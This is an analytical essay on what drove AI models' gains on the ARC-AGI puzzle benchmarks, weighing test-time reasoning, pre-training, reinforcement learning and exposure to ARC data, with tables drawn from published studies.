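Extra thinking doesn't help with a puzzle that a model can already solve. ARC Prize compared Google's models on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved with 138,000, over 1,400 times as many. Ninety-six tokens are too few to write out a single 10 by 10 grid at one token per cell. Deep Think may have used the extra tokens to check an answer it already had or to explore alternatives it didn't need.

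ARC Prize saw the same thing in o3. On puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, high effort consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer. Token count is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires. Average scores also don't show how unevenly the benefit falls. Most of the extra computation goes to puzzles that the model would have solved anyway or won't solve at all, and the score rises only because of the few that it needs the extra computation to solve.

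ARC Prize found that o3's slowest answers were the least accurate and that its wrong answers used the most tokens. This doesn't show that long reasoning makes answers worse, because hard puzzles both take longer and cause more mistakes. Testing whether extra thinking helps or hurts requires comparing different amounts of thinking on the same puzzle. The Gemini example does this, but only for one puzzle, which is far too few.

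Gemini 3 Pro's short answer also has two possible explanations. The puzzle might be easy for a strong model, or the model might have trained on so many similar puzzles that it recognised the rule at once.

### Models that answer without thinking first

The foundation's strongest claim for test-time compute is that models do badly on ARC without it. *ARC-AGI-3* explains this by arguing that base models can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, so they can't adapt to even an easy new task. It says this was still true of the latest base models in March 2026, but gives no scores with the claim.

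ARC Prize's tests from June 2025 support this claim for models of that time. Grok 3, a large model from xAI, scored 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 4.4%. Both scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Grok 3 Mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort for about the same cost per puzzle as Grok 3.

These are not base models in the strict sense, though. An earlier version of ARC Prize's leaderboard page listed GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 as examples of base LLMs, but their developers had trained both after pre-training to follow instructions and hold conversations. ARC Prize measures how well a finished model does in a single try without extended reasoning. This doesn't show how well a true base model would do with a thousand tries, which is what the search explanation is about.

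Newer scores for the static puzzles are rare. The clearest is from Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 1.5% on ARC-AGI-2 with thinking turned off, five months after the foundation made its claim. In Moghe and Chin's experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 15.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set when it answered directly. That is three times GPT-4o's score on the semi-private set, but far below any good reasoning model's.

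Neither ARC Prize nor the developers seem to have published a comparable score for the leading models of late 2026. The closest scores are for the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 35.2% or 96.7%, depending on the harness, with reasoning effort set to "none". But a game takes many turns, and the model can write notes between them, so setting reasoning effort to "none" doesn't remove test-time compute the way a direct answer to a grid puzzle does.

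### Why a leaderboard cannot isolate a cause

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish enough about their models for outsiders to tell which differences between versions mattered. When GPT-5.2 tripled the score of GPT-5.1, OpenAI might have improved the pre-trained model, trained it on more reasoning problems or more puzzles like ARC, or let it think longer.

Changing the effort setting is a better experiment because the model's weights stay the same. But it only measures how much thinking helps a model that has already learned to think. Qwen3.8-27B's large gain from thinking doesn't show whether the skill behind its chain of thought came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or practice. Turning thinking off may also exaggerate the gain, because a developer who expects customers to keep thinking on has little reason to train the model to answer well without it.

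New models can benefit from earlier search even at low effort settings, because a developer can train a model on solutions that an older one found by long reasoning, much as SOAR trained models on programs they had found. The gain would then appear on a leaderboard as a difference between model generations, even though test-time compute had produced the training data. Claude Fable 5.2 apparently scored 86.7% at low effort, which could reflect a better pre-trained model, better reasoning or training on the results of earlier search, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

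## How developers divided compute between training and use

How developers divided compute between training and use is further evidence about what caused the gains. Better pre-trained models would be a weak explanation if developers had stopped enlarging pre-training runs while ARC scores kept rising, but if the runs kept growing, they could have contributed to every new score. Developers publish few figures on their compute, so outsiders estimate most of them.

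### The case against pre-training

On 13 December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development* (2024). Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he said chips, algorithms and clusters keep improving, but that there is only one internet and developers had used up its data.

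OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed to prove him right two months later. It was a very large model without a trained chain of thought, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced it as the company's last of that kind. *GPT-4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists its output at $150 per million tokens, ten times the price of GPT-4o's. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI later retired GPT-4.5.

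But GPT-4.5 may have been a disappointing product without being a failure of pre-training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a trend to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months, and uses it to predict how much a model should gain from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted or slightly better.

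GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o looked poor because reasoning training offered a bigger gain for less money. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index, on which the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.1, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and o1 scores 142.7. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes GPT-4o as o1's likely predecessor and says the improvement between them did not take much more training compute.

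In a mid-2025 table, Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, only three times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch seems to have inferred the GPT-4.5 figure from the model's benchmark scores, so the figure can't be used to test whether extra compute raises those scores. The tenfold figure doesn't have this problem if it comes from knowledge of the training run.

xAI's Grok 3 gives a more direct test on ARC, because Epoch AI based its estimate on the hardware and training time. At 4.6 × 10^26 operations, Grok 3 used roughly 12 times as much as the estimate for GPT-4o, yet it scored 5.5% on ARC-AGI-1 against GPT-4o's 5%. Without a long chain of thought, a much larger training run gained almost nothing on these puzzles.

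### Splitting the gain on one chart

Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate what reinforcement learning adds from what longer outputs add. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the calculation goes as follows:

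1. Plot the reasoning model's score at several thinking budgets against the number of tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Follow the line back to the number of tokens that the older model used. The line is 6 points above the older model's score, so Ord credits 6 points to training.
3. Follow the line forward to the longest outputs, about 30 times as long. The score rises another 28 points, which Ord credits to test-time compute.

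Longer outputs therefore account for 28 of the 34 points, or 82%. The score rises by about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens (28 / log₁₀(30)). At that rate, doubling the length of the output would add about as much as the 6 points gained from training.

| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer outputs | Share from longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
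| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data and estimated the split at about half and half. They measured the effect of training by turning off the reasoning model's thinking. Ord points out that even with thinking off, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so some of the gain they credited to training came from longer outputs.

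Ord's split, like the earlier one between more effort and a newer model, depends on which change is counted first, and he counted training first. Counting longer outputs first would require a score that isn't on the chart, for the older model with 30 times its usual output. If the extra output didn't raise that model's score, training would get credit for all 34 points. If it raised the score by 20 points, perhaps by voting over 30 answers, longer outputs would get 20 and training 14. The experiments of Snell and colleagues suggest that the extra output would help. Ord's 82% is a good measure of how much of the improvement users have to pay for on every question, but it doesn't show that 82% of the improvement came from search over old abilities.

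### The price of a step up

In a second analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated how much compute each kind of improvement takes. He started with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so reinforcement learning needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same improvement.

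To compare test-time compute with pre-training, Ord used two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more test-time compute can replace 100 times more training compute. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before.

| Kind of compute | To go from about 20% to 80% on AIME | To match one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | | 100 times |
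| Test-time compute | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The last column is an educated guess, as Ord says. The middle column has more support. In a later OpenAI chart, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the scores of the company's models from about 26% to 88% on another version of AIME.

Ord also found that several families of OpenAI models improve at about the same rate on ARC-AGI-1, which works out at 30 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute. In ARC Prize's figures, o1's reasoning grew from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens between low and high effort and its score rose from 20.5% to 35%, a similar rate of 29 points per tenfold increase.

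His estimate for reinforcement learning fits ARC less well. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which by his estimate should raise the score as much as tripling the tokens, or about 14 points. At matching effort settings, the released o3 beat o1 by 20 to 26 points. Matching settings don't guarantee equal amounts of thinking, and o3 may have had other improvements, but the larger gain is some reason to think his estimate understates what training added.

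Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin because the slopes come from a handful of points on company charts. It also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a newer training algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO. It argues, too, that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of test-time compute.

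The cost of longer outputs also falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability drops by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because developers train small models on the reasoning of large ones.

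Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes that a gain should count as scaling test-time compute only if it comes from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. A longer programming job naturally takes more tokens, just as it takes a person more hours. ARC puzzles stay the same size, so on ARC this test amounts to comparing scores at equal cost. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 points higher on ARC-AGI-2 than the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same $0.81 per puzzle. By Redwood's definition, none of that gain came from scaling test-time compute, though cheaper tokens may have let the newer model think more for the same money.

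### What went into reinforcement learning

Until late 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training then let them cut pre-training tenfold with no loss of performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training give the same result as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the earlier kind of post-training.

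That is why Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the first drop between successive GPT models. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training problems and more time, while competitors were catching up. On this account, OpenAI cut back on pre-training for a while because the new methods offered more improvement for the same spending.

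The share spent on reinforcement learning varies widely between models. The first three figures below are from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, and the fourth is Ord's reading of a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch.

| Model | Reinforcement learning compared with pre-training |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Under 0.01% |
| NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% |
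| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% |
| Grok 4 | About 100% |

The tiny shares at the top are misleading because Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and NVIDIA used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Both benefited from reinforcement learning that other companies had done. Even R1's share depends on whether compute is measured in operations or chip time. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training, because the model spends much of its time writing answers. At the middle of each range, R1's 20% share of operations becomes about 40% when measured in chip time.

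While reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, developers could scale it up with little increase in the total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on it instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions. In Ord's example, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold, from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning and pre-training use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, since (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5.

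In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in compute for reasoning training to slow soon from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. Ord expected one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended.

Progress had not slowed by the middle of 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is about 15 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since the first reasoning models. Either reinforcement learning kept producing gains for longer than Ord expected, or other improvements sustained the progress.

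### Larger training runs in 2026

Pre-training is an obvious candidate because developers had started to enlarge it again. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a higher outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for the largest pre-training runs behind 2026 models, and names Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as a probable example and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a possible one.

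A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* shows where a number like that comes from. It assumes 200,000 H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, running for three months at 40% of their peak speed:

200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

All these inputs are guesses about what a leading company could afford in late 2025, so the result could easily be off by a factor of two or more. If it is roughly right, the biggest models of 2026 used about 60 times as much training compute as GPT-4 three years earlier, an increase of about fourfold a year. Most of the growth came late, since Epoch AI estimates that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

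Some developers had never accepted that GPT-4.5 marked the limit of scaling up training. OpenAI's staff said that training it took more compute than any single cluster could supply, and they were already discussing what the next tenfold increase would need. In January 2026, however, Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning, although companies were still improving pre-training.

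OpenAI's total computing power grew so fast that it did not have to choose between training models and running them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that it rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025. Research and training took more than half of the total in 2024 and about half in 2025. Half of the 2025 figure is still more than twice everything OpenAI had the year before. (Research includes a great many experiments, so this doesn't show how big the final training runs were.)

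The timing of the ARC results suggests that the largest training runs were not essential. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, two months before GPT-5.5, and solved 88% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in Imbue's test. Google hasn't disclosed how much compute it used, so it may have enlarged its pre-training earlier than its rivals. But Qwen3.8-27B, small enough to run on the contest's four graphics cards, scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 that summer. Evidently a model doesn't need to be enormous to do well on the puzzles once someone has worked out how to train it.

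Small models don't prove that large-scale pre-training was unnecessary, because a larger model may have written their training data. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train that larger model. If it should, the estimate for almost any recent model is too low, and nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Why the shares don't add up

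Even with complete accounts from every developer, no one could assign each kind of compute a fixed share of the credit, because a better base model also makes reasoning more productive. Suppose a puzzle takes ten dependent steps, and an older base model gets each step right 70% of the time and a newer one 80%. Reasoning training then teaches either model to notice a wrong step and try it once more, which raises the chance of getting a step right to 1 − 0.3², or 91%, for the older model and 1 − 0.2², or 96%, for the newer one. Raising each figure to the tenth power shows that the chance of solving the puzzle rises from about 3% to 39% for the older model and from about 11% to 66% for the newer one.

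| | Without checking | With checking | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older base model | 2.8% | 38.9% | 36.1 points |
| Newer base model | 10.7% | 66.5% | 55.8 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 7.9 points | 27.6 points | |

Together the two changes add 63.7 points. Reasoning training alone adds 36.1 and better pre-training alone adds 7.9, so the other 19.7 points appear only when a developer makes both changes. Pre-training therefore accounts for 7.9 points, or 12% of the total, if it improves first, and 27.6 points, or 43%, if reasoning training comes first. If a company spent 2025 on reinforcement learning and 2026 on a bigger base model, pre-training would appear to have become much more effective, even if neither method had improved.

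The better base model also makes training more productive. Under GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If each model writes eight answers to this puzzle without checking, the older one gets at least one right about 20% of the time and the newer one about 60%. The newer model therefore gets a useful signal three times as often from the same computation.

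Near the top of a benchmark, each of the two improvements instead leaves less for the other to add. If the older model got each step right 95% of the time and the newer one 99%, they would solve 60% and 90% of such puzzles without checking, and 98% and 99.9% with it. Checking would add about 38 points to the older model's score but fewer than 10 to the newer one's. This may help explain why effort settings changed the scores of the best 2026 models so little.

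## Whether models find the intended rule or rely on familiar puzzles

As the toy puzzle showed, a model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the designer intended. It might also recognise a rule from similar puzzles in its training instead of working it out. To find out how often this happens, researchers have asked models to state their rules, altered the puzzles, and looked for signs that the models were trained on ARC data.

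### Asking models to state their rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked three reasoning models to state the rule for each puzzle as well as produce the output grid. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 160 ARC-style tasks about 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. Each task has three test grids, and the designers meant the tasks to be easy for people. According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people originally scored 91% on ConceptARC and GPT-4 scored 25%.

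By 2025 the models had caught up, at least when they received the grids as rows of digits. The scores below are based on one attempt per test grid, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
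| People | | | 73% | |

(Claude's 60.2% would have been 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format had counted.)

The team then classified each rule by hand as capturing the intended idea, fitting the examples in some other way, or not fitting them. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and delete the first two, which fits every example but gives the wrong test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead picked the colour with the second-lowest number among the rarest colours, which happened to give the right answer.

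Both unintended rules use the order of the colour numbers, as "keep the smaller-numbered colour" does in the toy puzzle. The numbers are only labels, so a rule like this works by coincidence. Some other unintended rules used a shape's density as a clue to whether it lay under another shape, and others described each example separately.

The next table shows the rules behind correct grids. The models received text and could use Python.

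| Solver | Intended rule | Another rule that fits | Rule that fails the examples | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The gap may be smaller, because nearly a fifth of the human rules were missing or too vague to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%. Counting only correct grids with an intended rule lowers o3's score from 76% to 55% and the human score from 73% to between 54% and 68%.

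People also saw pictures, while the models saw digits. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same numerical shortcuts if given rows of numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that a high score on the text version shows humanlike abstraction. Their results weaken that claim regardless of how people would behave.

A model may not have used the rule it stated, but over 90% of the rules the team examined matched the grid that came with them. However, when the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the stated rule stayed in the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

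With images, by contrast, scores understate how often models find the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but drew only 29.2% of them correctly, and for Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) argues more generally that problems with perception lower scores on ARC-style tests.

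### Whether more thinking finds better rules

Beger and colleagues also varied o3's reasoning effort. The rule columns below combine their figures for correct and incorrect grids, so they cover all 480 test grids.

| o3, with text | Correct grid | Intended rule | Another rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68% | 54% | 21% |
| Medium effort | 77% | 55% | 28% |
| Low effort, with Python | 68% | 48% | 28% |
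| Medium effort, with Python | 76% | 57% | 29% |

Without Python, extra thinking added 9 points to the grid score but only 1 point to the share of intended rules. It mostly replaced rules that failed the examples with unintended rules that fit them. One would expect this from search, because checking a rule against the examples can't show whether it is the intended one. But with Python, nearly all the improvement was in intended rules. Each row comes from a single run, so the difference between the two patterns could be partly noise.

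### Changing the symbols

If a model has found a rule about shapes and colours, it shouldn't matter which characters stand for the colours. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2 at medium effort. They replaced the ten digits that stand for the colours with symbols such as !, ? and &, and changed nothing else. The scores are averages of two runs on the public evaluation sets.

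| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 79.0% | 65.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 23.0% | 15.1% |

The practice explanation predicts a drop like this, and Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has overfitted the model to the usual digits. But language models see many more grids of numbers than grids of punctuation in ordinary text and code, so symbols might be harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. A better control would keep the digits but shuffle which one stands for which colour. Familiarity with the digits could explain the whole drop, but GPT-5.2 still kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score without them.

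### Ten test grids for each rule

A model that has found a rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that creates new puzzles by combining a scene, a way of choosing objects and an action. For example, it might draw a box among scattered dots, choose the objects inside the box and turn them green. They generated 1,600 puzzles, each with three worked examples and ten test grids, and reviewed them all by hand.

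Eight open reasoning models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new tasks. The original puzzles have been public since 2023, so the models may have trained on them. But the new tasks also differ in ways that could make them harder. For instance, the solver must draw the count as stripes over the grid in the new counting puzzles, while the old ones usually required a separate bar.

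The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%. Even a solver that used the right rule every time but made random slips on one grid in ten would get all ten right on only 35% of tasks. If Qwen's mistakes had been spread evenly at random, it would have completed only about 1%. It therefore seems to have found the full rule for some tasks and only part of it for many others. The tasks were mostly solvable, since the models between them got all ten grids right on 69%.

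*BDH-CQ* (2026) reports the same kind of inconsistency in a system that reasons in internal numbers instead of text. The system solved 78% of ConceptARC's test grids, but on 52 of the 160 tasks it solved only one or two of the three grids.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked for shared concepts inside the models. They recorded Qwen's activity just after it had read a task's three examples, then measured how similar this activity was across tasks. In 73% of comparisons, the activity for a task was closer to that for another task with the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, than to that for a task with a different action. Chance would give 50%. The figure was still 72% when they compared only tasks that looked alike. Memorised answers can't explain this, because the tasks were new. The model seems to represent "recolour" or "move" as a concept shared by many puzzles, although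 they haven't shown that it uses this representation to solve them.

Three examples may be too few for some systems to find the right rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC, the small image-based network described earlier, on the new tasks. It got 18% of the test grids right with three examples per task and 77% with 24, which was more than any of the reasoning models got with three.

### Newly written puzzles and other uses of a rule

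*PotARCin* tested five models of early 2026 on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks written by hand. Besides the usual grid, it asked each model to use the rule in five other ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether each of five new examples follows it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

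The models had one attempt at each part, mostly at low reasoning effort.

| Model | Public tasks, grid | Public tasks, all five uses | P-ARC, grid | P-ARC, all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 6.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

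Gemini and Claude look equally good on the public grids, but Gemini is about 20 points ahead when the models have to pass all five tests. Part of the drop from one test to five is expected, because a model that passes each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time if its failures were independent.

*PotARCin* also reports that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written as a program. On public tasks where a model had written a correct program, it misjudged about 7% of the candidate examples, and 16% of the examples it invented were wrong. However, each test started a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again from the examples. A contradiction may mean only that it found the rule in one run and missed it in another. Models do worse at spotting people's mistakes. On P-ARC, they accepted between 47% and 71% of people's wrong answers, perhaps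 because such answers often follow a plausible misreading of the rule.

Test-time compute also helps models with these other uses of a rule, not just with filling in a particular grid. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five tests on 37.6% of public tasks with a thinking budget, but on only 21.8% without one.

*PotARCin* reports a sharp drop in scores on resized puzzles. The models' programs scored between 57% and 79% on examples close to the originals, but only about 3% on a much broader set. This drop is weak evidence of shallow understanding. In one original puzzle, the grids are three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell in each row decides the row's colour. The broader version uses wider grids divided into three regions, which a person who saw only the original examples would have little reason to guess.

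The 24-to-53-point fall in grid scores on P-ARC is more worrying, but it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar puzzles from the effect of harder ones. The P-ARC designers think their tasks are harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2, but only two or three colleagues tried each one to check this. As a rough comparison, Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.0% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 69.2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with two attempts allowed at each. Claude scored 64% on P-ARC with one attempt. That is about what a puzzle set nearly as hard as ARC-AGI-2 would produce, even if practice played no part.

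Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are harder to explain this way. It solved 88% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in Imbue's test but only 45% of P-ARC. Either low effort or practice on the public puzzles could explain much of the gap. Claude used about twice as many thinking tokens on P-ARC as Gemini or GPT-5.4, though the three used similar amounts on the public tasks. A model that had practised on the public puzzles would probably need fewer tokens for them, but harder puzzles also take more tokens.

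### Gemini and the colour code

The clearest sign of ARC data in a frontier model's training comes from ARC Prize's tests of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours, but the model wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid".

ARC's own software uses those colours for 3 and 6. Nothing in the numbers indicates them, and even random guessing from ARC's ten colours would match both only about once in 90 tries. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is represented well enough in the model for it to recognise the format from the layout of the numbers alone.

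The quotation is strong evidence that Gemini's training included ARC material. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on ARC deliberately, because the public puzzles and code and articles about them have been online for years. It also doesn't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. Most importantly, knowing that 3 means green doesn't help anyone find a rule. Chollet and colleagues believe that exposure to ARC material helps models solve the puzzles, but they say they can't measure by how much.

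Other developers have disclosed some training on ARC. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on public puzzles, as Chollet said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 data but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2.

### How practice could get around a hidden test

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a developer could prepare a model for the hidden puzzles without seeing them, by repeating the training cycle described earlier. The model invents puzzles and solves them, a verifier discards the wrong answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the right ones. Eventually the practice puzzles cover the possible ARC puzzles so densely that almost any hidden one resembles a puzzle the model has already solved. Suppose that ARC puzzles combine up to three ideas from a list of 100. There are 161,700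 ways to choose three, so a million practice puzzles would cover each combination about six times on average. The real number of ideas is unknown, and the same three ideas can combine in many ways, but a large developer can train a model on a very large number of puzzles.

This works best when the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, so the paper recommends that designers make future hidden sets different from anything they publish.

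The puzzles are fairly easy to generate. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a free program that can reproduce the original examples of public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and make any number of new ones. When Mondorf and colleagues generated their 1,600 tasks, only 6.2% had an inconsistent or ambiguous rule that needed correcting. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, trained mostly on synthetic puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation's published evidence that this has happened with frontier models is the Gemini quotation, which shows that Gemini was exposed to ARC data but not that it was systematically trained on synthetic puzzles. Training on a large number of synthetic puzzles also wouldn't be enough by itself. The Hanoi contest team trained on 36,000 of them and gained nothing on real ARC puzzles, because the synthetic puzzles were too different from the real ones.

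### The case against practice as the main cause

Hidden puzzles still rule out the simplest kind of cheating, since a model that had memorised only public answers would score close to zero on them. The semi-private puzzles could have leaked, but the private puzzles never leave the contest's computers, and four teams using open models scored above 85% on them in the 2026 contest.

Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, from 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 69.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it trained neither model specifically for that version, so memorisation of its public puzzles is an unlikely cause. This is weaker evidence against practice in general, because both versions use the same format and many of the same ideas, and Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out training on other kinds of grid puzzle.

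ARC-AGI-3 is a bigger change because it uses interactive games, and practice on static grids can't fully prepare a model for a game whose goal it has to discover. In July 2026, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on these games, the highest score of any model at the time. But The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the game format became public, so Anthropic could have trained the model for the games, although nobody has shown that it did. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* also describes replays in which earlier models inferred the wrong rules. In one game, for example, Opus 4.7 confidently settled on a wrong theory.

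A more basic reply is that people practise too. Adults come to ARC with decades of experience of objects, patterns and puzzles, and ARC Prize publishes training tasks so that solvers can learn the format and the background ideas. We accept that a student who passes an exam of new algebra problems can do algebra, even if they practised on a thousand others first.

The comparison is limited because ARC Prize's human testers solved the ARC-AGI-2 tasks with no training on the format, while a model might have seen thousands or millions of similar puzzles. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence is based on how efficiently a system learns, so under it this difference matters even if both get the same score. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do now, provided that the skill carries over to other problems.

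### A test that could separate the explanations

A model trained on ARC could memorise answers, become familiar with certain families of puzzles, or learn a general skill for finding rules. The table shows what each would allow the model to solve.

| What the model learned | A puzzle from its training | New grids for a practised rule | Practised ideas in a new combination | A rule that uses an unpractised idea |
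|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Puzzle families | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| A general skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, with more thinking |

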